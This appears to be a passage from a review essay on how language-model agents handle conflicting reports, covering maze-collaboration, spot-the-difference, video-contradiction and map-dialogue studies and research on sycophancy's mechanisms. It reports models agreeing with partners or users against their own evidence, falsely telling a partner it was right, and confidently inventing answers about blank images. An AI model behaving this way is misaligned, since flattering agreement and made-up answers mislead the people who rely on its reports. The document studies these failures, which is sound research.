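In another maze dialogue, an agent correctly takes back a claim about its own map. Grok-3-mini, a smaller xAI model, proposes moving from (1,2) to (2,2), which it describes as open on the pair's combined maps. Its partner, Google's gemini-2.5-flash, objects that (2,2) is a wall on its own map and suggests going back. Grok-3-mini answers that the map Gemini shared earlier showed that cell as open. Gemini replies, "You are absolutely right!", apologizes for misreading its map, and agrees to the move.

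As in the grok-3 exchange, an agent apologizes and drops a claim about what its own map contains. Here, though, grok-3-mini pointed to the list in Gemini's own earlier message, which Gemini could check, rather than asking Gemini to trust a report about a cell it couldn't see. Gemini could also reread its map, which did show an open cell. The retraction agreed with both the list and the map, so the total evidence supported it.

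However, the transcript doesn't show whether Gemini checked. A model that apologized whenever its partner objected would have written the same reply, and the partner's words arrive in the user's role, which might encourage such apologies. One way to find out would be to have the partner misquote the earlier map and see whether Gemini still apologized. Davidson and colleagues didn't run this test, so the dialogue shows a warranted revision but doesn't prove that the model can tell a good correction from a bad one.

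In one dialogue, gemini-2.5-flash wrongly corrects gpt-4.1. Gemini misreads its own map and lists (3,2) as open, while gpt-4.1 lists the cell as a wall, as its map shows. Gemini points out the conflict and asks gpt-4.1 to check again. Gpt-4.1 thanks Gemini and writes that it has double-checked and that Gemini is correct, but then repeats that the cell is a wall on its map. It proposes that they avoid the cell until they settle which of them is right.

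Gpt-4.1 replies as if admitting a mistake, but it keeps its original report. The study's caption is therefore only partly accurate in describing this as going along with the incorrect correction. Gpt-4.1's proposal to avoid the disputed cell is also sensible.

Gpt-4.1's unwarranted step was telling Gemini that it was correct. Gpt-4.1 had just reread the only direct evidence it had, and that evidence contradicted Gemini's correction. When Gemini gave way to grok-3-mini, it had an earlier message or other record that supported its partner, but gpt-4.1 had none. Gpt-4.1 also never asked Gemini to reread its map, although only gpt-4.1 had checked twice. As a result, the pair treated a real wall as uncertain, and Gemini had no reason to look for other mistakes in its reading.

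Agents can check some corrections without relying on either one's map. In a dialogue between two instances of gemini-2.5-flash, one proposes a route that jumps from (4,1) to (4,4). The other points out that these cells are not adjacent, so the move is illegal. The first agent can confirm this from the rules and coordinates alone, so it can accept the correction without trusting its partner.

An agent can also fail by paying its partner too little attention. One instance of claude-sonnet-4, from Anthropic, walked into a wall and afterward wrote that it should have checked the map information its partner had provided. Two instances of Google's gemini-2.5-pro made a different mistake when one proposed moving down and the other simply agreed. The first then double-checked its map, found a wall at the pair's new position and asked what its partner could see. The partner replied that its map also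 showed the wall. At least one of them could have prevented the move by checking its map a turn earlier. If their copies of the map did not overlap, the partner's reply can't have been a second independent sighting.

### Scores alone and in pairs

These dialogues are hand-picked, so they don't show how common such failures are. The scores cover all the games, but they measure how well pairs did, not why they failed.

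About half of the 32 models came close to solving every maze alone when they could see the full map. Roughly a third did significantly worse when they had to combine two half-hidden copies. Nearly all did worse again when they had to work with another instance of themselves, and Davidson and colleagues call this drop the collaboration gap. They plot the solo scores without printing the exact values, but they do give figures for the pairs:

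| Model, paired with itself | Average score | Mazes solved |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-5 | 0.99 | 97% |
| grok-3-mini | 0.90 | 82% |
| o3 | 0.88 | 66% |
| gemini-2.5-flash | 0.76 | 64% |
| gpt-4.1 | 0.55 | 23% |
| claude-sonnet-4 | 0.48 | 23% |
| grok-3 | 0.41 | 13% |
| gpt-4.1-mini | 0.39 | 1% |

Partial credit can make the two columns differ a lot. Pairs of gpt-4.1-mini covered more than a third of the distance on average but almost never reached the goal. gpt-4.1-mini and o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, can each solve these mazes alone, so the large difference between their results in pairs must come mostly from how they work together.

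Their opening messages suggest one reason. In its first message, o3 stated that row 0, column 0 was the top-left corner, listed the contents of every cell row by row, and asked about the hidden cells next to the start. It also named its coordinate format, "(row,col)." Gpt-4.1-mini mentioned only the two cells next to its starting position and asked what its partner could see. An opening like o3's would have exposed the coordinate mismatch between the grok-3 agents. (Such a message from a stronger model also improves the results of weaker pairs.)

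Gpt-5 avoided the problem by using unambiguous notation, writing "r1c2" for row 1, column 2 in one dialogue. The grading software was not set up for this format and marked the game as a failure. According to the researchers, all of gpt-5's recorded failures in the main experiment came from this kind of grading problem, so its true success rate was higher than 97%. It also did almost as well on 8 by 8 and 10 by 10 mazes, where the other four strong models tested in pairs declined considerably.

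Grok-3 did much better with grok-3-mini than with another instance of itself. Two instances of grok-3 solved 13% of the mazes. When grok-3-mini replaced one of them, the pair solved 57% if grok-3 wrote the first message and 67% if grok-3-mini did. Davidson and colleagues observe that grok-3-mini challenges incorrect moves and does not simply defer to weaker partners. This fits the idea that a partner that objects can stop bad moves. But grok-3-mini is also better at the task in general, and the scores don't show how much of the improvement came from its objections rather than its clearer messages or more accurate map reading.

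A strong agent did not always make up for a weaker partner. Two instances of o3 averaged 0.88, but when o3 worked with gpt-4.1-mini, the average was 0.77 if o3 started and 0.62 if gpt-4.1-mini did. The researchers found this surprising because either agent could block a move by refusing to agree, so o3 could veto every bad move. But o3 could block only the moves it knew were bad. It saw about half of the walls on its own map and had to rely on gpt-4.1-mini's reports for the rest. Even if it never gave up a correct observation, it could still lose the game by believing a false report about a hidden cell.

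It could not avoid that risk by refusing to believe its partner, either, because its own copy rarely shows a whole route. A further analysis supports this. Davidson and colleagues took 53 pairings of 13 models, sampled 50 dialogues from each, and had two models label what the agents did. They combined some of the labels into a grounding score:

```
X = (R + number of grounding steps taken by both agents) / 8
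```

Each agent could establish the start and the goal, share its map, and try to merge the two maps. R is 2 if the agents reconciled their maps at the outset, 1 if they did so gradually, and 0 if they never did. Across the 53 pairings, higher grounding scores were associated with better results (a correlation of 0.69).

Pairs that planned more than three moves ahead averaged 0.75, against 0.47 for pairs that planned only locally. But planning ahead helped only when the agents had exchanged information. In the researchers' statistical model, it made no significant difference at a grounding score of 0 and added about 0.24 to the result at a score of 1. That makes sense because an agent that plans a long route without its partner's map must guess what the hidden cells contain. To benefit from planning, it has to accept many claims it can't check.

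Agents earn grounding points for exchanging maps even if the maps are wrong. The two grok-3 agents both stated the start and the goal and shared their maps, so they would earn at least half of the available points. The analysis is also observational. Stronger models may share their maps more often and solve more mazes for other reasons, and the researchers' adjustments for model strength may not fully remove this effect.

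### How often the agents disagreed

The same labeled dialogues provide the study's only statistics on conflict. The two labeling models recorded whether the agents disagreed and classified each disagreement as factual if it concerned the contents of a cell or whether a move was legal, or non-factual if it concerned strategy or a failure of grounding, such as different coordinate systems. The agents disagreed in 1,472 of the 2,628 dialogues analyzed, or 56%.

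Davidson and colleagues use odds ratios to report how features of a pair change the odds of disagreement. An odds ratio multiplies those odds. For example, if two different models had a 50% chance of disagreeing (odds of 1), an odds ratio of 0.60 would lower that chance to 37.5%. The comparison group is medium-strength models for the rows about strength, and Anthropic models for the row about Google.

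| Feature of the pair | Outcome | Odds ratio | Statistical evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both agents use the same model | Any disagreement | 0.60 | p < 0.05 |
| A weak model starts | Any disagreement | 0.69 | p < 0.10 |
| A weak model replies | Any disagreement | 0.88 | Not significant |
| A Google model starts | Factual dispute, if they disagree | 1.91 | p < 0.01 |
| A weak model starts | Factual dispute, if they disagree | 0.60 | p < 0.01 |
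| A strong model starts | Factual dispute, if they disagree | 0.59 | p < 0.01 |

The second row provides little evidence that weak models defer more, although the researchers write that weaker models "appear more compliant." The result is only marginally significant, meaning that it falls short of the usual 5% threshold. Generally compliant models should also object less when they reply to a partner's opening, but the estimate for weak models in that position is closer to 1 and not significant.

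The last two rows show why a low rate of disputes does not necessarily mean deference. Weak and strong starters have almost the same odds ratio for factual disputes, but Davidson and colleagues suggest opposite explanations. Strong models may describe the maze clearly enough to leave less to argue about, while weak models may be less inclined to argue. The statistics alone don't show whether a pair had no conflicts or didn't mention them.

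Pairs of identical models also disagree less often, possibly because two instances of one model describe mazes in the same way, make the same mistakes, or give in to each other more easily. They don't always choose the same conventions, though, as the grok-3 dialogue shows. When identical models did disagree, they were about as likely as other pairs to argue over strategy or grounding (odds ratio 0.97).

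The researchers describe Google's models as the most combative, but the ratio of 1.91 covers only dialogues that already contained a disagreement. Google starters were not significantly more likely to disagree. A dispute also doesn't necessarily mean that an agent resisted a false claim. Gemini-2.5-flash, for example, started the dispute with gpt-4.1 by misreading its own map.

Most importantly, the study didn't count how often agents deferred to their partners. Its labels don't show which agent gave way, whether that agent had been right, or whether it checked anything first. The study gives the grok-3 exchange as an example of a non-factual disagreement and the exchange between grok-3-mini and Gemini as an example of a factual one. Both therefore count as conflicts, although in one an agent abandons a correct observation and in the other an agent fixes a mistake. To measure unwarranted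 acceptance, researchers would have to compare each retraction with the agent's own map and the earlier dialogue.

The labels are also imperfect. Agreement between the two labeling models was 0.72 on whether a disagreement had occurred and 0.70 on whether it was factual, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Agreement was only 0.48 for disputes about strategy or grounding, which include the coordinate mismatches that matter most here.

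All 32 models date from 2025 or earlier. The near-perfect results of gpt-5 show that the collaboration gap was already closing for the best of them, but it persisted in smaller models released later. In October 2026, Shi and colleagues reported that GPT-5.4-nano solved more than 85% of 6 by 6 mazes when it could see the full map, but almost none when two instances each saw half of the map and exchanged their full responses.

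That experiment is hard to compare with the original because it differs in two ways. The agents exchanged a fixed number of messages about each move, and Shi and colleagues used only mazes with a single correct solution. They suggest that the agents may have had difficulty using long or noisy messages. They did not examine whether the agents also gave up correct observations.

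## Agreeing with a partner against one's own image

When two agents give conflicting reports about a maze, it is often hard to tell who is wrong, because either may have misread its copy, or the two may have used different coordinates. *Sycophancy Undermines Epistemic Vigilance in Cooperative Vision-Language Tasks* (Sarkar, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) avoids much of this difficulty with a simpler game, a version of "spot the difference" played by pairs of vision-language models, which accept images as well as text. Each model sees one image that its partner cannot see. The two must talk to find out whether the images are identical and, if they aren't, what the difference is.

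Sarkar and colleagues found that models often overlooked decisive details in their own image and agreed with their partner, even when nothing justified it.

### Why the game isolates the problem

Suppose both images show the same kitchen, but the kettle is red in A's image and blue in B's. When B writes that the kettle in its image is blue, A cannot check the claim because it never sees B's image. But A's own image stays in its context window, so A can look at the kettle there again before every reply.

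In the kitchen, A can believe B's report without doubting its own observation, because both can be true and together they give the answer. In the maze, by contrast, if A reads a cell as open and B reports a wall there, A has to doubt its own reading to believe B. A kitchen agent can trust B completely and still reply, "Mine is red." If it writes instead that the images match, it can't defend this by saying that B knows better, since B has never seen A's image.

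B's report gives A some reason to doubt its own reading, because the two images are nearly the same. Suppose half of all pairs are identical, the other half differ in one of 20 objects, and each agent misreads 1% of objects. Before the conversation, the chance that the kettles differ is 2.5%, and the chance that they match but exactly one agent misreads its kettle is about 1.9%. So when the reports conflict, the chance of a real difference is only about 56%, and the chance that A misread its own image is about 22%. A should therefore look again, but it should not change its report without looking, because its report of "red" is still right 78% of the time.

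Two agents can wrongly judge their images identical without either one giving way. If the images differ only in a kettle and neither agent mentions it, they will miss the difference without ever disagreeing, which is a failure to search. If half the pairs are identical, two agents that always agreed that their images matched would still get half of the verdicts right. Dialogues show whether an agent gives way when the images differ and one agent describes something that conflicts with the other's image.

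### Seeing, comparing and objecting

Even in those dialogues, an agent that wrongly agrees may have failed at any of three steps, and each step needs a different test.

| What A failed to do | What happened in the kitchen | How a researcher could detect it |
|---|---|---|
| See | A took its red kettle for a blue one | Ask A about its image before B has written anything |
| Compare | A would describe its kettle as red, but never set that against B's report | Give A both descriptions and ask whether they conflict |
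| Object | A registered the conflict and still wrote that the images match | Look for the conflict in A's private reasoning or internal activity |

An agent may agree with its partner because it noticed the problem and kept quiet, or because it never saw the problem. In the second case, the agent needs better vision. Making it more willing to disagree could do harm, because it would defend its mistakes.

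A model that overlooks evidence in its image could have failed at any of these steps. But Sarkar and colleagues also reduced the errors by steering models away from sycophancy. This is unlikely to have improved the models' vision, so at least some of the errors probably arose after the model had seen what it needed. In *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, Pandey found that models tested on text alone sometimes agreed with a user's false belief instead of objecting, even though an internal signal still marked it as wrong.

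### When the words match but the meanings don't

Two speakers can also agree because neither notices that they mean different things. Neither then overrides an observation, because no message seems to conflict with one. In *Grounded Misunderstandings in Asymmetric Dialogue*, Li, Gatt and Poesio (2025) measured how often this happens to people in the HCRC MapTask dialogues, in which a "giver" guides a "follower" along a route.

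The collection has 128 dialogues and 16 pairs of maps. About half of the 267 landmarks differ between the two maps in a pair. Some appear on only one map, some have different names, and 16 appear twice on the giver's map but once on the follower's. The researchers used OpenAI's GPT-5 to label every mention of a landmark with the landmark the speaker meant and the one the listener understood. One of the researchers checked 504 mentions by hand and found at least one error in 5.6% of them.

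Outright misunderstandings were rare. The two people settled on different landmarks in only 239 of the 13,077 mentions (1.8%), and in another 26.0% they had not yet settled on an interpretation. The rate of misunderstanding was 12% for landmarks that appeared twice on the giver's map, compared with 0.2% for landmarks that were the same on both maps.

One dialogue shows how such a misunderstanding begins and ends. The giver's map has two landmarks called "vast meadow," and the follower's map has only the upper one. The giver mentions a meadow, meaning the lower one. The follower asks, "a vast meadow?" and the giver repeats the name. Each has heard the other use the right words, but they mean different places. Then the follower adds that this meadow is "just below the blacksmiths and carpenters." The giver can find that spot on their own map, and for a while both talk about the upper meadow.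 Much later, the giver mentions a vast meadow again, meaning the lower one, and the follower can't place it.

Repeating a description back would expose the coordinate mismatch in the maze, but it is a weak check when the description fits more than one thing. The giver who hears "a vast meadow?" looks at the map and finds one. It helped to add a second description that the first did not imply.

### Can models tell when a meaning is shared?

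Li and colleagues used these labels in their 2026 paper to test whether vision-language models notice such cases. The model reads part of a dialogue with one mention of a landmark marked, and answers yes or no to whether the two people mean the same landmark. In the instructions, the researchers warn the model that the maps may differ and that people can mean different things even if the dialogue sounds smooth.

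The researchers then varied what the model received along with the dialogue. These are the results for Qwen3-VL-8B, which did best of five models in preliminary tests:

| Given with the dialogue | Correct when meaning was shared | Correct when not yet settled | Correct when misunderstood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 59.0% | 69.1% | 47.3% |
| Both maps | 82.2% | 52.3% | 45.6% |
| Giver's map only | 87.9% | 44.1% | 37.2% |
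| Follower's map only | 87.2% | 41.9% | 25.5% |
| Written list of landmarks and differences | 81.0% | 54.0% | 36.8% |
| Two blank images | 22.0% | 91.3% | 86.6% |

Maps made the model much more likely to answer yes. This improved its results on shared meanings, which make up most of the cases, but worsened them on the rest. Overall accuracy rose from 61.4% without maps to 73.7% with both maps, but a program that always answered yes would have scored 72.1%.

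The rows with a single map are the most relevant to agents, because an agent in a conversation has only its own evidence. When the model had only the follower's map, it caught about a quarter of the misunderstandings, compared with almost half when it had no map. This is partly understandable, since a follower's map with one parked van doesn't show that the giver's map has two. But the giver's map shows both vans, and the model still caught only 37% of misunderstandings with it.

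Poor vision doesn't explain these results. When asked to list the landmarks on each map, Qwen3-VL-8B found 81% of them, and 96% of the names it gave were correct. The test with a written list is even stronger evidence. The list showed which landmarks appeared on only one map and which appeared twice, so the model didn't need to see anything, but it still missed 63% of the misunderstandings.

The model failed to compare what each person had said with what each map contained. Li and colleagues conclude that it relied too much on the maps and too little on the dialogue. If a landmark is on the maps, the two people could both mean it, but only their conversation can establish that they do. The model treated the landmark's presence on the maps as evidence that they did. With both maps, its average confidence in its answers was 91%.

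The result does not hold for every model. With both maps, the share of yes answers rose in four of the five models, but in Qwen3-VL-4B it fell from 37% to 23%. Gemma-3-12B mostly answered no either way, perhaps because the Gemma models read the maps less accurately. All five models are small, with at most 12 billion parameters, and the researchers turned off reasoning in the Qwen models. Larger models that reason before answering might do better.

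Errors in the labels may also make Qwen3-VL-8B's record look better in the table than it is. GPT-5 could see both maps when it produced the labels, and Li and colleagues describe a dialogue in which it made a mistake similar to Qwen3-VL-8B's. The giver had confused the finish with the start, and the two people misunderstood each other for nearly half the conversation, but GPT-5 missed this from the beginning. If GPT-5 also labeled other misunderstandings as shared understanding, Qwen3-VL-8B got credit for making the same error.

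A failure to object cannot explain this result, because the model took no part in the conversation. In their conference slides, Li and colleagues describe the model as an overhearer that cannot ask for clarification or repair a misunderstanding. People also understand less when they overhear a conversation than when they take part in it. A model that could ask "which van?" might do better, but only if it first suspected that something needed clarifying.

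### A user who contradicts the video

An agent can also have evidence that plainly conflicts with what someone tells it about the same scene. *EgoArgus* (Tang, Liu and Yen, 2026) tested this with first-person video, like that from a wearable camera. The model acts as an assistant that watches the video and reads what the user says. In one example, the user says a faucet is off, but the video shows water running from it.

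The main test has 6,978 questions, each with four possible answers. To create the contradictory questions, the researchers had Gemini-3.1-Pro write plausible dialogue that conflicts with the video, and at least one of the wrong answers fits that dialogue. Human annotators checked the results. Other questions use dialogue that helps, dialogue that is beside the point, or dialogue that contains the whole answer. Seven models had these average scores:

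| How the dialogue relates to the video | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| The dialogue has the answer and the video is irrelevant | 71.0% |
| The answer requires both | 63.0% |
| The dialogue is on the same topic but doesn't help | 45.2% |
| The dialogue is unrelated | 41.5% |
| The dialogue contradicts the video | 18.5% |

Guessing would score 25%, so the contradictory dialogue did more than confuse the models. It drew them toward particular wrong answers.

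The fall from 63.0% to 18.5% overstates the effect of the contradiction, though, because the first figure comes from questions where the dialogue supplies useful information. A fairer baseline is how well a model answers the contradictory questions when it sees only the video. Tang and colleagues measured this for four of the models on 200 questions:

| Model | With contradictory dialogue | Without it |
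|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-2B | 16.0% | 57.0% |
| InternVL3.5-4B | 13.0% | 56.0% |
| Cosmos-Reason2-8B | 10.5% | 51.5% |
| Molmo2-8B | 27.5% | 61.5% |

This control separates failing to see from the other two failures. Without the dialogue, the models still got 38% to 49% of the questions wrong, so poor understanding of the video accounts for many of the errors. But removing the dialogue while keeping the same video raised accuracy by 34 to 43 points.

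Some of the correct answers without dialogue must have been lucky guesses. As a rough correction, suppose that each model either could find the answer in the video or picked one of the four options at random. A score of 57% then means that Qwen3.5-2B could find about 43% of the answers. With the dialogue it got only 16% right, so on at least 27% of the questions it answered wrongly even though it could find the right answer without the dialogue. The same calculation gives minimums of 21% to 28% for the other three models.

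A multiple-choice answer can't show whether the model failed to compare the two sources or failed to object. In Qwen3.5-2B, the internal representations of the video and the dialogue are clearly separate by the middle layers. Tang and colleagues point out that the model can therefore follow the dialogue without having mixed up the two sources, but that doesn't show that it detected the conflict between them. Too little attention to the video doesn't fully explain the errors either. When the researchers artificially increased that attention, accuracy on contradictory questions was 18.5% even at the strongest setting, while accuracy on questions that needed both sources fell to 37%.

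The results look better in a second part of the benchmark, where the models watched short computer-generated scenes and decided whether the user needed help and, if so, when to step in. On scenes where the dialogue contradicted the video, six of the seven models scored between 0.76 and 0.91 on a measure that penalizes both missed cases and false alarms, where 1 is perfect. Models may be better at speaking up when their task is to decide whether to speak up. However, a model can warn about a running faucet without noticing that the user claimed to have turned it off, so a good score doesn't prove that the model compared the claim with the video.

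Unlike a partner in spot-the-difference, the user in these tests is talking about the same scene the model sees in the video, so the user's claim and the model's own evidence can conflict, as they do when two agents disagree about one maze cell. A person usually knows whether they turned off a faucet, so some deference would be reasonable if the video were unclear, but in these questions the video determines the answer. An agent that receives its partner's messages as user messages may defer in the same way, but Tang and colleagues did not test pairs of agents.

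### Two views of one room

In *Communicating about Space*, Sikarwar, Mishra and colleagues (2026) tested pairs of instances of the same model that see a computer-generated room from different positions. One instance, the Answerer, has a question about the room and can exchange up to 10 rounds of messages with the other, the Helper, before answering. The 1,250 questions are of five kinds: which object both agents can see, how many objects of one type the room contains, which object is closest to or farthest from another, in which direction an object lies, and whether a top-down map of the room is correct.

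Pairs of university students also answered 250 of the questions and got 95% right. The best model, Gemini-3-Pro with its reasoning mode on, scored 72% on the same questions. When asked whether the map was correct, people scored 94%, while even the best models did little better than chance.

To find out how much of the difficulty came from the conversation, Sikarwar and colleagues gave both images to a single instance of each of two of the models. Qwen3-VL-32B scored 65% alone and 53% in a pair, and Gemini-3-Flash, with reasoning on, scored 78% alone and 68% in a pair. So talking to a partner lowered accuracy by 10 to 12 points. But deference can't explain most of their errors, because the models still got 35% and 22% of the questions wrong, respectively, when they had both images and no partner.

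The researchers then read 150 failed dialogues between instances of Gemini-3-Pro and classified the errors. (A dialogue could contain several.)

| Type of error | Share of errors |
|---|---|
| Misperceiving an object or its color or size | 19.7% |
| Failing to match objects between the two views | 46.1% |
| Misjudging positions, directions or layout | 34.2% |

The first row covers failures to see the image correctly. In one dialogue, the Helper got the color of a window's blinds wrong, and the Answerer relied on that mistake and reached a wrong answer.

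Most of the errors in the second row are failures to compare objects. The agents sometimes decided that two different objects were the same, as in the vast meadow example. They also made the opposite mistake, as when both described the same white cabinet and concluded that there were two. Vague descriptions caused other errors. For example, a Helper that mentions "a dark brown door" in a room with several doors hasn't given its partner enough detail to compare.

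Errors in the third row can also involve accepting a claim without asking what supports it. In one dialogue, the Helper states that a red cabinet is on the wall directly behind the Answerer. The Helper can't see which way the Answerer is facing, so it must have inferred this, wrongly. The Answerer replies that the Helper is probably facing that wall, and the two build on the mistake. The Answerer could have asked where the cabinet was relative to something they could both see.

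None of the error types covers an agent that notices a conflict and keeps quiet, so the classification can't show how often agents failed to object. The closest measure is how often pairs recovered after starting to reason wrongly. Gemini-3-Flash judged whether they had recovered from the transcript, both images and the correct answer, and the researchers kept only the dialogues on which two runs of the judge agreed. Human pairs recovered in 79% of the dialogues where they had gone wrong, compared with 28% for Gemini-3-Pro and 8% for Qwen3-VL-32B.

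These rates partly reflect accuracy, because the judge's instructions describe a failed recovery as one that leads the pair to a wrong answer. Pairs that answer more questions correctly will therefore tend to have higher recovery rates. The human rate is also probably based on only a few dozen dialogues, since people got only about 12 of the 250 questions wrong. Still, the gap is large and consistent with how the conversations went. People quickly agreed on a few objects that both could see and described everything else in relation to them. They used about 200 words per dialogue, while the models averaged 438, and the Gemini models kept introducing new objects until late in the conversation. If a pair never agrees on which objects it shares, mistakes are harder to notice because there is little for a later message to contradict.

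Models can match objects much better than their recovery rates suggest. Finding the object that both agents can see is almost the reverse of spot-the-difference. One of the wrong options is usually an object of the same type with a different color, size or position. Gemini-3-Pro found the shared object 92% of the time. Turning on reasoning mode raised this score from 64% to 77% for GPT-5.2 and from 78% to 87% for Gemini-3-Flash, but it did not help either model with directions or maps.

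## Whether this deference is sycophancy

Sarkar and colleagues attribute the differences their models missed to sycophancy. This is a claim about why a model agreed with its partner, so the agreement alone cannot prove it. The full argument depends on four premises, and each has at least one rival explanation.

| Premise | Rival explanation |
|---|---|
| The agent had evidence against the claim | It misread its map or image, so nothing it took in conflicted with the claim |
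| It registered that evidence | It registered only a vague doubt, or had little confidence in its own reading |
| It gave way to a pull toward agreement | It weighed the report as evidence, or followed the norms of cooperative conversation |
| This is the same pull that models show toward users | The partner's messages arrived in the role reserved for a user |

Some definitions need fewer premises. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (Li, Barry and colleagues, 2026) calls a response sycophantic only if a user expresses a belief or preference, the response shifts toward it, and the shift makes the response less faithful to the evidence. A model that changes its answer because of good new evidence is therefore not sycophantic. This definition requires a user but ignores the model's motive. *Peacemaker or Troublemaker* (Yao, Shang and colleagues, 2025) instead considers motive and doesn't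 require a user, calling an agent sycophantic when it agrees too much with another agent because it puts harmony ahead of its task.

### Did the agent have evidence against the claim?

Researchers can often tell whether deference is sycophancy by checking what information they gave the agent. In the grok-3 dialogue, Agent 1 accepted that a cell was a wall although its own map showed the cell as open. An agent that believes a false report about a hidden cell usually has no evidence against it, so it isn't giving up anything it knows, however readily it accepts the report.

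Sycophancy is harder to identify with images, because a model may misread them. In the first-person video study, misperception explained many errors but not all, since models avoided some once the researchers removed the contradictory dialogue. That dialogue came from a user, though, not from another agent.

### Did it register that evidence?

Even if an agent can read its map correctly, it may not have done so when it wrote its reply. Researchers look for signs of this inside the model. Hong and Quan (2026), in *To See or To Please*, replaced images with a plain black picture and asked nine vision-language models the same questions about them. They first measured whether the black picture made statements such as "The image is completely black" more likely:

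```
LAD = max over a of [ S(a | black picture) − S(a | real image) ]
```

LAD stands for latent anomaly detection, a is one of a fixed set of such statements, and S is the statement's average log-probability per token. A score above 1.5 means at least one statement became about 4.5 times as likely per token, which Hong and Quan took as a sign that the model had detected that the image was missing. They then measured how much the image affected the probabilities of the answer's words, and checked whether the model answered the question anyway.

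Hong and Quan use "visual sycophancy" for cases where a model registers the black picture and its probabilities depend on the image, but it still makes up an answer. This happened in 28.1% of 9,000 cases, with rates ranging from 0.9% for Qwen3-VL-32B to 71.8% for Pixtral-12B. In another 47.8% of cases, the model refused or pointed out that the image was blank. Human annotators found no hint of a problem in 20 of 25 sampled sycophantic answers, so the text alone rarely reveals what the model registered.

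Earlier versions of the paper put the overall rate at 75.9%. They counted a response as sycophantic if the model assigned it a higher probability than a stock refusal. But a model almost always assigns its own response a higher probability than a fixed sentence, even when that response is itself a refusal. Hong and Quan corrected the error and narrowed their claim about the models' internal states. They had trained probes, which are simple classifiers that predict a property from a model's internal activity. The probes distinguished black pictures from real images with at least 99% accuracy, but this shows only that the models' internal activity reflects whether a real image is present, not that a model can represent the correct answer internally while giving another.

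The study also had no partner and no user pressing for an answer. Hong and Quan write that "visual akrasia," meaning acting against one's own better evidence, would describe the behavior equally well. Models can fail to mention a problem they have registered even when there is nobody to agree with. Evidence that an agent registered a conflict with its partner but stayed silent therefore doesn't show that it was trying to please.

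Pandey's study of text models comes closer to the premise, because it found an internal signal that marked the user's specific belief as wrong. For images, *Uncertainty, Not Concealment* (2026) gives reason to doubt that the signal is so definite. The researchers showed models matching and mismatched image-text pairs, and a probe could tell the two apart, but not very well. It scored 0.638 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A simpler program that only compares images with text scored 0.595.

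They then tried steering, which means adding a chosen pattern to a model's internal activity as it runs. If InternVL2-8B had been suppressing the verdict "contradicts," strengthening the pattern for a mismatch should have produced that verdict. "Supports" fell from 89.8% to 83.1% of verdicts, "inconclusive" rose from 8.5% to 16.9%, and "contradicts" stayed at zero. The researchers conclude that the signal represents uncertainty. However, no model they tested answered "contradicts" in any condition, so the models may not give that verdict under any circumstances.

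Whether deference is sycophancy depends partly on the agent's uncertainty, since an agent that often misreads images may be right to defer. In the earlier kitchen example, the chance that the two kettles differed was 2.5% before the conversation. Suppose now that A misreads 10% of objects and B misreads 1%. If A sees a red kettle and B reports a blue one, there is about a 76% chance that A misread its own image and a 17% chance that the kettles differ. A should look again, but if it has no time, its best guess is that the kettles match. An observer who knew that A's first reading was correct might call this sycophancy, even though A made the best guess it could with the information it had.

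### Agreement or evidence?

Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, argue that researchers have paid too much attention to the user's approval. They think sycophancy about facts occurs when a model gives a user's claim too much weight during in-context updating, their term for the useful process of revising answers because of new information in the context window.

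In one study, researchers took multiple-choice questions that a model had answered correctly and added a claim supporting a tempting wrong answer, varying only the source the claim was attributed to. All four models tested (GPT-5.6 Terra, GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5) were far more likely to adopt the wrong answer when it came from an apparently credible source, such as an expert, than when it came from the user. The models also followed a source more often when the prompt gave it a better record of accuracy. When the user and a more credible source supported different wrong answers, models that changed their answer usually sided with the source.

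A pure urge to please the user would not produce this pattern, but the models may still have given some claims the wrong weight. Suppose a model assigns 90% probability to its own answer and 5% to a tempting wrong one, odds of 18 to 1, and a source then asserts the tempting answer. Suppose also that half of the source's mistakes land on that answer. If the source is right 90% of the time, its claim has a likelihood ratio of 0.9/0.05 = 18, and the model should consider the two answers equally likely. If the source is right only 60% of the time, the ratio is 0.6/0.2 = 3, and the model should still favor its own answer by 6 to 1. An agent that deferred to both sources would be too credulous, even if it deferred to the more reliable one more often.

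Credulity is a third possible explanation, besides reasonable updating and a pull toward agreement. A credulous agent gives too much weight to whatever others report, whether or not agreeing would please anyone. Shapira and colleagues propose a similar explanation.

The same study also tested whether the audience matters. The model was told either that the user would see its answer and might reply, or that only an independent grader would see it. The user's false belief had about the same effect in both conditions. This is good evidence that the model wasn't telling users what they wanted to hear while privately judging otherwise. It is weaker evidence against a trained habit of agreeing, because a habit could persist when the user isn't watching. Models also followed an unsupported claim more often when it came from the user than when it came from a neutral third party, so the source of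 a claim has some effect of its own.

Experiments on two smaller models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, support the link between sycophancy and updating. Shapira and colleagues searched for the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) that contributed most to sycophantic answers and least to ordinary ones, then set 1,000 of them, about one in ten million, to zero. The models became less sycophantic and kept most of their general abilities, but they also became less responsive to reliable sources, even when those sources corrected a mistake.

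When the researchers repeated the search using only examples with reliable sources, they found about a third of the same weights. For comparison, repeating the original search with different sycophancy examples found 70% to 85% of them. The two behaviors therefore rely on some of the same weights, but not all.

In Sarkar and colleagues' experiment, steering models away from sycophancy reduced their errors, but this may not mean that a wish to agree caused those errors. Shapira and colleagues found that steering against sycophancy, and prompts that warned against it, also made models less likely to accept claims from credible sources. Steering may simply have made Sarkar and colleagues' models give less weight to their partners' reports, which would reduce errors whether the models had been eager to agree or merely credulous.

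A cleaner test applies pressure without offering any new claim. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) compares users who state a wrong opinion with users who push back without saying anything of substance. The tests used only questions that each model had shown it could answer. Empty pushback changed 10.7% of Mistral-7B's answers and 0.8% of Gemma-2-9B's, and for both models it was the least effective kind of pressure. But it changed 38.6% of Llama-3.1-8B's answers, while a stated wrong opinion changed 32.8%. Repeated doubt can be slight evidence of a mistake, but it should rarely count for more than a specific alternative answer. A pull toward agreement, or at least away from conflict, is therefore plausible for Llama and much less plausible for the other two models.

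*Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) found no general tendency to conform when the evidence was clear. The researchers gave models a version of Asch's conformity experiment with easy perceptual questions. When the prompt didn't name the experiment, every model's conformity rate was statistically indistinguishable from zero. gpt-oss-120B conformed on 96.7% of the critical trials when the prompt named the experiment and gave the model an agreeable personality. It probably recognized the famous experiment and reproduced the expected result.

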